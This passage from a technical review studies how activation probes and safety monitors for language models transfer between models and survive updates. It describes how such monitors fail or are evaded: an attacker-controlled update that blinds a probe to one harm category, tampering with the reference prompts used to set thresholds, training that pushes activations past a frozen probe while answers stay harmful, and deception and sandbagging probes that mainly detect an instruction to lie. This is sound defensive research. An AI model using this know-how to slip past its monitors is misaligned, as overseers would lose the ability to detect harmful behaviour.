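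Nearly all of OLMo's shortfall came from the sentiment category. The classifier recognised only 6% of its sentiment examples, compared with 86–100% in each of the other eight categories. Yet the shared probe separated positive from negative sentiment in OLMo with an AUROC of 0.968. The information had therefore reached the shared space, and the decoder or the verbaliser probably lost it. The descriptions would not have revealed this failure to a reader, because the verbaliser writes fluent text even when it misses the relevant property.

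An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 used a single ridge map instead of a bus. It mapped 45 feature directions from a sparse autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-3-27B's space and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them. A sentence-embedding model then compared these descriptions with those Qwen's own verbaliser gave for the original features. The cosine similarity was on average 0.16 higher for the matching feature than for the others. Mixing each direction with an average Gemma activation, to make it more like the verbaliser's usual input, raised the difference to 0.21.

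Both differences were well above chance, so some of each feature's meaning transfers. But the chosen features covered very different subjects, such as war, music and cooking, and a description could match the subject but get the specific meaning wrong. One feature for food and recipes became a feature about cooking mushrooms. Someone with only the Gemma description would have had no reason to doubt it.

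## Does a probe keep working after its own model is updated?

A probe is easiest to reuse on an updated version of its own model, because the frozen probe can usually take the new activations as input without a map between the two versions' representations. How well the probe still ranks examples depends on the kind of update and the property it detects. Even if it ranks them well, it may start to flag far too many examples or far too few.

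### Distillation and instruction tuning

The most encouraging results come from Tsatsos, who trained a harm probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the other instruction-tuned by the developer. He also measured each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activation of safe prompts to the average activation of unsafe ones. The updates rotated this direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

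| Successor | Rotation | Change in AUROC from base model | Share of separation predicted from rotation | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | 83% | 91% |
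| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | 96% | 99% |

Unlike the AUROC column, the last two columns compare the frozen probe with a native probe trained on the successor. Their metric is d′, the distance between the two classes.

The prediction assumes that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with the same spread σ, with their centres d′σ apart. Along a probe that points from one centre to the other, the centres are the full d′σ apart, but along a probe at an angle θ to that line, they are only d′σ cos θ apart. The spread is still σ because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction, so the angled probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For a rotation of 30 degrees, this share is 87%, so a d′ of 2 falls to 1.73 and the AUROC falls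 from 0.92 to 0.89. Even on this argument, the rotations in the table should reduce the probe's performance only moderately.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference between the class averages is (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in the successor, a rotation of 30 degrees. A probe that reads only the first coordinate still measures a difference of 2. If both coordinates have a spread of 1 within each class, a native probe can also use the second coordinate and reach a separation of 2.31. The frozen probe then keeps 87% of that separation, as predicted from the angle. But if the second coordinate has a spread of 5 instead, it hardly helps the native probe, which reaches only 2.01, and the frozen probe keeps 99%.

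Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between kept and predicted shares has a p-value of 0.035, calculated from only four numbers, and the difference has no consistent sign for the instruction-tuned models. The native probes are also an imperfect basis for comparison, since each learned thousands of weights from about 400 prompts.

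Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the harm direction. Across the eight successors, the angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. The largest change, a gain, came with one of the smallest rotations.

These results don't rule out a small loss. For the distilled models, the uncertainty intervals extend down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow because the tests share most of their training prompts. Still, the results are consistent across all four families, and the AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from a second benchmark.

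Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model often work on its chat version too, according to two studies that Tsatsos reviews. Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of the Mistral-7B chat model with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model. This preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. For the first Gemma 2B model, however, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse in the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The features remained relevant but became active in different patterns, so a feature description written for the base model may no longer fit.

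### Updates that make probes stale

Other kinds of further training have damaged probes much more. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small models during training and then let the training continue. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance. An affine map from the new activations to the old ones brought them back to the performance of native probes in all nine cases tested, so the activations still contained the information.

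A frozen probe can fail whether or not the information it was trained to read is still in the model. In another of Dingeto's experiments, an extra training objective pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself from a text description. Freshly trained probes then lost accuracy too, so the information itself was gone. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a test of its general performance would not have revealed the loss.

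Reinforcement learning on a coding reward had a milder effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that pair several names with words, insert distracting text, and then ask for the word paired with one of the names. A probe trained on the base model initially read the right word from the activation 86.4% of the time. At the end of the coding run, the frozen probe was right 71.4% of the time and a refitted probe 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

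The other half may be information that the model no longer encodes in a form a linear probe can easily read, but the experiment can't establish this. On a similar measurement in the same paper, refitted probes showed no clear decline during training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always change activations enough to affect a probe much. Tsatsos tested several checkpoints trained this way, and their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but this is weak evidence about updates that change a model more.

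*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering two common ways of changing a model after release. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, which developers can keep separate or merge into the weights. QLoRA trains such a correction for a quantised model.

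Duan trained four kinds of probe at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after up to twelve updates to each model. Training each probe on five samples of the training data gave 2,520 tests.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, two methods, both models | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
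| Quantisation, three other methods, Qwen only | 360 | −0.006 | 2.5% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. The exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,680 independent fine-tuning tests, because these tests come from only eight trained corrections, four for each model. Merging a correction changes almost nothing, as expected, so the merged tests add little independent evidence.

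The property the probe detected mattered about as much as the update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow detail of the text, which a model may encode along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the drop for personal information may also be specific to this experiment, since one of the corrections trained the models to rewrite text containing it.

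Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, which was the most stable case here, so other probes may do worse. But XSTest probes aren't always stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that Bakker and Louizos found probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUROC on the same prompts after LoRA training taught Qwen2.5 models to refuse. That training used at most 512 examples, so a short fine-tune can damage a probe more than distillation on 800,000 samples.

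A probe's AUROC can fall after an update even if the probe still works, because the model's beliefs have changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them false beliefs. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. A frozen probe for Qwen3-14B's beliefs became worse at separating real from fictional entities, with its AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.65. If the model now believes that some fictional companies exist, an accurate belief probe should score them higher, which lowers the AUROC. The AUROC fell only to 0.75 when Nutter and colleagues trained the update on the base model and then added it to the chat model, a method that also distorted the model's other beliefs less. For Llama-3.3-70B, both methods left the AUROC almost unchanged.

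Developers who run many probes may want to know which to check first. Duan trained models to predict each probe's loss from information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the distance between the class averages. For a type of update left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a language model left out of the training data, the correlation was only slightly better than the table's, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. This is unsurprising with only two language models to learn from, but such forecasts would be most useful for a new model.

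### A good ranking with a bad threshold

An update that changes every score s to ks + m, where k is positive, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can greatly change the share of scores above a fixed threshold.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The AUROC and the threshold are the same in every row of this table.

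| Effect of the update on the scores | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |
| All scores multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 93% |
| All scores halved | 0.0002% | 5% |
| Multiplied by 1.5, then raised by 1 | 19% | 98% |

Shire and Kim found changes of this size in real models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze the probe and the threshold, and replaced the model with a public successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or is below 0.70 after the update, and none of the 18 probes met either criterion.

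The share of benign prompts flagged rose most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores increased for both classes. At a nearby layer, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

The opposite happened when version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from about 0.98 to 0.97. This is close to the row above in which all scores fall by 1. This failure is more dangerous because users complain about false alarms, but nobody notices a missing alarm. Only one of the 18 tests failed this way, so its frequency is unknown.

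Nine of the ten rises came from updates to base models, mostly the step from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The share of benign prompts flagged changed much less in later preference and reinforcement-learning stages. Across four such stages in the OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 models, it stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. Shire and Kim caution against concluding that early updates are riskier, because prompt format could explain part of the difference. In eight of the nine base-model tests, both models read raw prompts, while the models in the later stages read prompts in chat format.

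A more controlled experiment suggests the type of training data affects how well a probe keeps working. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral-7B model on general instructions and another on data about safe behaviour, each for 25 steps. At the worst layer, the probe's false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Longer training did not raise the rate further. They think safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but each result comes from a single training run.

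A change in the mean and spread of the benign scores explains most of these failures. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, a normal distribution puts a share

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

of benign prompts above the threshold T, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a closer fit, Shire and Kim took the actual scores from the old model and shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and spread. In 63 tests whose predictions they had registered beforehand, the resulting change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90% of the time. A shift alone managed 73%. The method was less accurate where the rate had moved most, with 77% within that factor. It also uses the updated model's scores on the test prompts, so it explains the changes but can't forecast them.

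The formula does give developers a quick check after an update. They run a stored set of benign prompts through the new model, compute μ and σ, and see whether the estimated rate has doubled or halved. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the true rate had doubled or halved, and correctly flagged no such change in 90% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold worked about as well, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the doublings and halvings.

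High similarity between the two models does not guarantee a stable threshold. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-alarm rate more than tripled. Duan's good results for quantisation don't show whether a threshold stays stable, because they concern ranking and Duan did not report false-alarm rates at a frozen threshold.

### Repairing a stale probe

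The available repairs differ in the data they need and in what they fix.

| Repair | Data needed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Recentring and rescaling the activations | Unlabelled activations with the same mix of classes as the probe's training set | False-alarm rate 1.0–1.7 times its target (Shire and Kim) |
| Resetting the threshold | Stored benign prompts, 1,000 in the experiment | False-alarm rate 0.98–1.02 times its target (Shire and Kim) |
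| Realignment | Activations of both models on the same unlabelled texts | All 111 stale probes repaired (Duan); native performance in nine of nine cases (Dingeto) |
| Refitting | Labelled examples run through the new model | Median of 98% of the lost AUROC (Duan); about half of the lost accuracy (Ravulapalli and Chadha) |

Many probes subtract an average from each coordinate of the activation and divide by a standard deviation before applying their weights. Recentring and rescaling means recomputing these averages and standard deviations on the new model while keeping the weights and threshold. This worked when Shire and Kim used the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful. When they used ordinary traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the false-alarm rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target, and in eight of nine cases the result was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

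In the earlier example, benign scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, so a balanced training set averages 1.5. Ordinary traffic is almost all benign, so its average is close to 0. Recentring on that traffic shifts its average to 1.5, which raises every score by about 1.5. The threshold of 2.33 then flags about 20% of benign prompts instead of 1%.

A simpler fix is to reset the threshold by running the stored benign prompts through the new model and picking the score that 1% of them exceed. This corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't change how the probe ranks prompts, so detection may not return to its old level. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, resetting the threshold brought false alarms down from 15% to about 1%, but detection fell from 79% to 35%, below the 40% that the probe had achieved on the base model. In most of the other tests, detection stayed close to its old level or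 rose. Even with thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms on each updated model, the probes in Duan's tests caught fewer positive examples than before, with a median loss of 3 to 12 percentage points depending on the property.

The stored prompts have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, even though the model hadn't changed. The stored prompts also have to be safe from tampering. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000, those ten use up the 1% of prompts allowed to score above the threshold, which pushes the threshold above every benign prompt. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

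A developer without a trusted benign set could instead use unlabelled traffic, setting the new threshold to flag the same share of it as the old one did. This works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. If that share rises from 1% to 5%, the threshold moves up to keep the flagged share the same, and more harmful prompts fall below it. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection then dropped to between 20% and 32%.

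Realignment repairs the ranking by fitting a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, as one would for two separate models, and applying the old probe to the result. It needs no labels, but it does need the old model, or its saved activations, for the same texts. In Duan's experiment, the AUROC of probes for personal information had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Duan used a lenient standard for a successful repair (recovering half of the loss or bringing the AUROC above 0.70), but the average recoveries were nearly complete.

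Dingeto also tested how complicated the map has to be. A map that only rotated the activations recovered about half of the performance the probe had lost to drift. Full recovery required a map that also stretched or sheared them along roughly 16 to 64 independent directions. Continued training therefore changes the activations in ways beyond rotation, although most of this extra change is confined to a small part of the space.

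A realigned probe usually needs a new threshold too. In Shire and Kim's tests, a ridge map left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a Procrustes rotation did so in 13 of 27. One likely reason is that regression maps reduce the spread of the scores, as they do between separate models, while a rotation preserves lengths. The ridge map can repair more of the ranking, but it is worse for the threshold. Realignment doesn't always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which label-free alignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe but sometimes levelled off below it, and sometimes did worse than the frozen probe.

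Refitting is the most direct repair, and it doesn't always require new labels. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and retrain the probe with the same labels. Realignment has little advantage for a probe of this kind. It is more useful when the labelled data are private or lost, or when many probes need repair at once. It also helps when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, because an update changes those labels and someone has to collect them again. In that case, though, realignment recovers the old probe's reading, which may no longer match what the new model does.

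### Models trained against a probe

All these repairs assume that the update wasn't designed to defeat the probe. Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompt. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts. Detection in that category fell by at least 10 percentage points, even after they reset the threshold. Neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-alarm rate revealed the drop, because AUROC was averaged over all categories and the false-alarm rate was based only on benign prompts. Testing the probe on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the attack, though the attacker had not tried to evade that check.

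Developers may also train a model against a probe deliberately, hoping that lower harm scores will lead to less harmful behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed and an early Mistral 7B. The model writes an answer, the probe gives a score z(h) to the activation h at each token, and training minimises

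average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL

A positive score indicates harmfulness, and the first term has no effect once the score is below −1. The KL term, weighted by β, penalises the model for changing its predictions on ordinary instructions.

With a frozen probe, the activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, but the answers remained harmful. A developer who watched only the probe's scores would have concluded that the training had worked. Suppose harmful answers have the activation (1, 1), harmless ones have (−1, −1), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Training can move the harmful answers to (−1, 1), where they get the same score as harmless ones and the first term of the loss is zero. The second coordinate still separates the two classes, and the rest of the model can still use it.

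Updating the probe after every training step prevents this, because the next probe will read the second coordinate. In the experiments, training this way greatly reduced harmful answers and preserved most of the models' general ability. The trained Llama model rarely refused, but it often reinterpreted the request, as when it answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Each update reused the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers and recomputed only their activations, so it needed no new labels. A similar experiment with deception probes made Qwen3-14B more honest.

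New probes could still detect the property after the training. For both harmfulness and dishonesty, a probe trained from scratch on the finished model reached about the same AUROC as one trained on the original model. Dingeto cites a similar finding by Wehner and Fritz (2025) that retraining the probe restores detection after a model has learned to lower the old probe's score.

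## Does a successful transfer show that both models represent the same concept?

A harm probe trained on one model can work on another even if the two models don't represent harm in a similar way. The transfer succeeds if the probe's scores on the second model correlate with the labels of the test prompts. Similar representations of harm could produce that correlation, but so could the map between the two models' representations, some other property that both models encode, or information that the second model encodes but never uses.

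### The map may do the work

Using labels to fit a map M can build the label into the map. If the source probe has weights w, the carried probe has weights Mᵀw, and a suitable M can turn w into any weights at all. Choosing M to reduce classification errors is therefore the same as training a new probe on the target, and the source probe contributes nothing. The same is true of a final layer with ten outputs if the rows of its weight matrix W are linearly independent, because a suitable M can then make WM equal to any ten-row matrix.

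Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether model stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different features. They added coloured backgrounds to the handwritten digits in MNIST. They trained one network to classify the digits, with colours assigned at random, and another to classify the colours, with digits assigned at random. They then joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network and trained only the stitching layer between them, using labelled images in which each digit always had the same background colour. Wherever they placed the stitch, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks are therefore compatible, although one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

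The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour with no digit in them, and stitched it into one trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer. They also replaced the first network with noise, drawing one random vector for each class and making many noisy copies of it. When they stitched this noise into a network trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy was at least 96.6% from the third block of layers onwards, compared with 76% for the same network on photographs.

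Smith and colleagues think stitching worked mainly because the activations formed well-separated clusters. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets, provided the centres are in general position, so it can send each cluster to a region that the second network labels correctly. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise to the clusters.

Defenders of stitching have several answers. Except in the first colour experiment, the tests with plain colours and noise train the stitch on a task that the second network never learned, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge departs from normal practice. Stitching can also fail. Noise reached only 4–5% accuracy in the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, and a network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% when stitched into the ImageNet network. Bansal and colleagues also found that an untrained network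 stitches badly, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using such a network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. These answers show that a stitch can't separate the classes by itself, but a low stitching penalty may still show only that the first network separates them, by whatever cue.

Another possible answer is to fit the map without labels, but this is not always enough. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, marked CIFAR-10 images with coloured pixels that revealed each image's class. Neither network had seen such pixels in training. The stitch learned to use them even when it was trained only to reproduce the second network's activations. Athanasiadis and colleagues detected this by swapping the pixel patterns between classes and measuring how much agreement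 with the second network fell.

Their solution tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it almost the same activation as the image. If that network relies on a coloured pixel, the adjusted image has to keep the pixel but doesn't have to keep the object. They then train the stitch to match the second network's response to these artificial images, and test it on ordinary ones. Agreement between a network that relied on the pixels and one that relied on the objects fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their random starting weights remained much more compatible. So far, the method has only been used on image classifiers, and it would be harder to apply to text because tokens can't be adjusted gradually.

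The same problem can arise with a probe. Suppose model A records whether a request is harmful (u = 1 or −1), while model B records only whether it is long (v = 1 or −1). If harmful requests in the fitting data are usually long, so that u and v have a correlation of 0.9, least squares predicts u as 0.9v. On test requests with the same correlation, A's harm probe, applied to these predictions, has an AUROC of 0.95, even though B doesn't represent harm.

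Fitting the map on neutral text makes this less likely. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* argues that a transferred direction can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions the map matches, because its maps were never fitted on texts about the concept. The example suggests a weaker conclusion. If harm and length have a correlation of 0.05 in the neutral text, the slope is 0.05, but AUROC is still 0.95 because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. In a real map with thousands of coordinates, other errors would probably hide such a weak link. Even so, the test data should also break the correlation, for example by including short harmful requests and long harmless ones.

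Another control is to repeat the procedure with meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task itself (described in Yoo and Skapars, 2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*). Smith and colleagues tried a version of this control by stitching a digit-recognition network to itself and moving every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch learned the wrong labels too, especially in later layers, so its success with the right ones is weak evidence that the two halves match. For a probe transferred through a label-free map, one can shuffle the source probe's training labels. Its AUROC on new texts should then be about 0.5, and a consistently higher figure would suggest that test texts had leaked into the training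 data.

### Both models may encode the same surface cue

Even a perfect map between two models can't correct a probe that detects the wrong thing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes for malicious requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. But naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words, mostly exceeded 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, reached 94–98%.

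Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons, so these similar scores don't prove that the probes rely on wording. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83–100% as harmless.

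The training data explain much of this. The benign prompts came from general instruction datasets and the malicious ones from attack benchmarks, so phrasing predicted the label about as well as harm did. The models could recognise harm, since three of them classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly when asked directly, but the probes had learned an easier cue. The probes also caught only 0–43% of the malicious prompts in two datasets they hadn't been trained on. A badly placed threshold could account for part of that failure, because each of these test sets contained only malicious prompts, but it wouldn't explain why rephrasing had such a large effect.

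A probe trained to detect harm may instead detect how a request is phrased. Models from different families surely all encode phrasing, so a good map would transfer such a probe with little loss, and the result would look like a successful transfer of the concept of harm. A text-only classifier trained and tested on the same prompts gives some idea of this risk. Tsatsos compared one with his probes and found that the probes did clearly better on XSTest, but their advantage was as small as 0.03 AUROC on other prompts.

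Transfer may filter out some cues, though. On one task, Bakker and Louizos found that a shorter prompt lowered AUROC by 8.1 points for probes used on the model they were trained on, but changed it by only 1.1 points on average for transferred probes. They suggest that the strongest probes on a single model rely on brittle features that stop working when either the model or the prompt changes. If so, a successful transfer is evidence against cues peculiar to one model, but not against cues in the text, since every model receives the same text.

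In deception experiments, the misleading cue is often the instruction to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models that answered factual questions under a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) asking for either honest or false answers. The probes read the last token of the answer, and their AUROC was at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction. Kumar scored these cases separately:

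| Model | Successful lies, AUROC | Correct answers despite the instruction, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

These probes detect that someone told the model to lie. A detector of false answers would have failed on the second group. Kumar notes that the probes could still be useful if they detect an intention to deceive, but the results fit equally well if they only detect the prompt.

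Kumar's text-only baseline didn't reveal the problem. It performed at about chance, which makes the probes appear to detect something deeper than text. But the baseline presumably wasn't given the system prompt, since the prompt alone would have revealed the label. The model's activations can carry a trace of that prompt to the end of the answer. A fair text-only classifier therefore needs all the text the model processed.

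When Kumar asked the 27B model to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate and robot, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. In a second experiment, which used a different layer, a probe trained with four of the styles added to its data reached 0.983 on the other four, and a probe trained without them reached 0.921. Kumar concludes that the original failure came from narrow training data, but much of the recovery came from something other than the added styles, probably the change of layer.

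*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, trained with different system prompts, facts, token positions and layers. The choice of system prompt accounted for most of the variation in performance.

One can therefore test a probe on deception produced differently from its training examples. Kumar's 27B probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs, meaning it usually scored them as less deceptive than honest answers. Yoo and Skapars had milder failures with Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-played deception, reached 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then split the training activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They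 picked around 15 components using labelled examples from the new tasks and retrained the probe on the old data, which raised the two figures by 0.22 and 0.23. The original probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full probe. So activations can contain a more general signal that the original probe mixes with cues from its training scenario.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It reports that, in Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on spontaneous deception (lies that nobody requested) was almost perfect on instructed deception, while transfer in the other direction was weaker. The first probe can't simply have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, because it was trained on spontaneous lies. The result concerns a single model, but it would be a good starting point for a test between models.

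Prompt length needs a separate check. Padding may have disturbed Phi-3 in Nyoma's test, so it is safer to write honest and deceptive prompts of equal length from the start.

### Readable information may go unused

Suppose two coordinates of B's activation both record whether a request is harmful, but B's later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would classify requests perfectly, even though changing that coordinate would not affect B's answers. If the map connects A's harm direction to the second coordinate, the transfer succeeds but doesn't show that B uses the information as A does.

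An intervention can test this by changing the activation and observing the output, but the result can depend on the direction of the change. Suppose an activation is (2y + n, n), where y is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and n is noise unrelated to harm. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers 2y exactly. But harmful and harmless requests differ on average by (2, 0), so adding (1, −1) to the activation also changes the second coordinate, which contains only noise. If later layers use that coordinate to set the tone of the answer, the answer could change for a reason unrelated to harm.

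*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that when a probe is fully corrected for covariance, multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector parallel to the difference between the class averages. In the example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (2, 0), which is the better direction for steering. The paper also tested truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was.

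The best token position for probing can also differ from the best one for steering. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a probe detected almost no spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, yet steering directions computed there were especially effective. A researcher who tests steering only at the position where the probe works best could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

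The causal evidence for transferred directions is mixed. Steering vectors transferred between model families usually lost more of their effect than probes did, but most still had a clear effect. In Nyoma's experiments, adding a deception direction to honest runs produced incoherent text rather than lies in all eight cases. This may only mean that the direction was added too strongly or in the wrong place, so it doesn't show that the model never uses the direction.

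Successful steering isn't conclusive either, because strong steering can create activations that never occur in normal use. One can test normal use more closely by removing the direction while the model runs and checking whether this changes the relevant behaviour more than removing a random direction does. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they haven't run this test on the components they describe as general.

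### What passing every control would establish

Each control rules out a different explanation for a successful transfer.

| Control | Result that counts against a shared concept |
|---|---|
| Fit the map on neutral, unlabelled text | The probe transfers only when the map is fitted on the concept's own texts |
| Shuffle or shift the labels | Meaningless labels transfer equally well |
| Train a text-only classifier on everything the model reads | It matches the carried probe, also on reworded prompts |
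| Match prompt lengths | The advantage disappears or reverses |
| Hold out a way of eliciting the behaviour | The probe works only in the format it was trained on |
| Intervene on the target's activations | The behaviour changes no more than with a random direction |

If a probe passed all six tests, the target would very likely have a direction that tracks the property for reasons other than wording, length or prompt format. The map would match this direction to the source model's without having learned the label, and the target's later layers would respond to it. For most purposes, that would justify saying the two models share the concept.

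Even after a successful transfer, the two models could disagree about where the concept applies. They might agree on every test request about weapons and drugs, while only one of them also treats detailed questions about medical doses as harmful. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical. The models could therefore differ on new kinds of request, and a developer who relies on the transferred probe would need labelled examples of those requests to find out.

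A failed transfer also doesn't show that the two models represent different concepts, because the right map may exist even if the fitting procedure didn't find it, as Smith and colleagues note about stitching.

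## When can a reward model or value estimate be reused on another language model?

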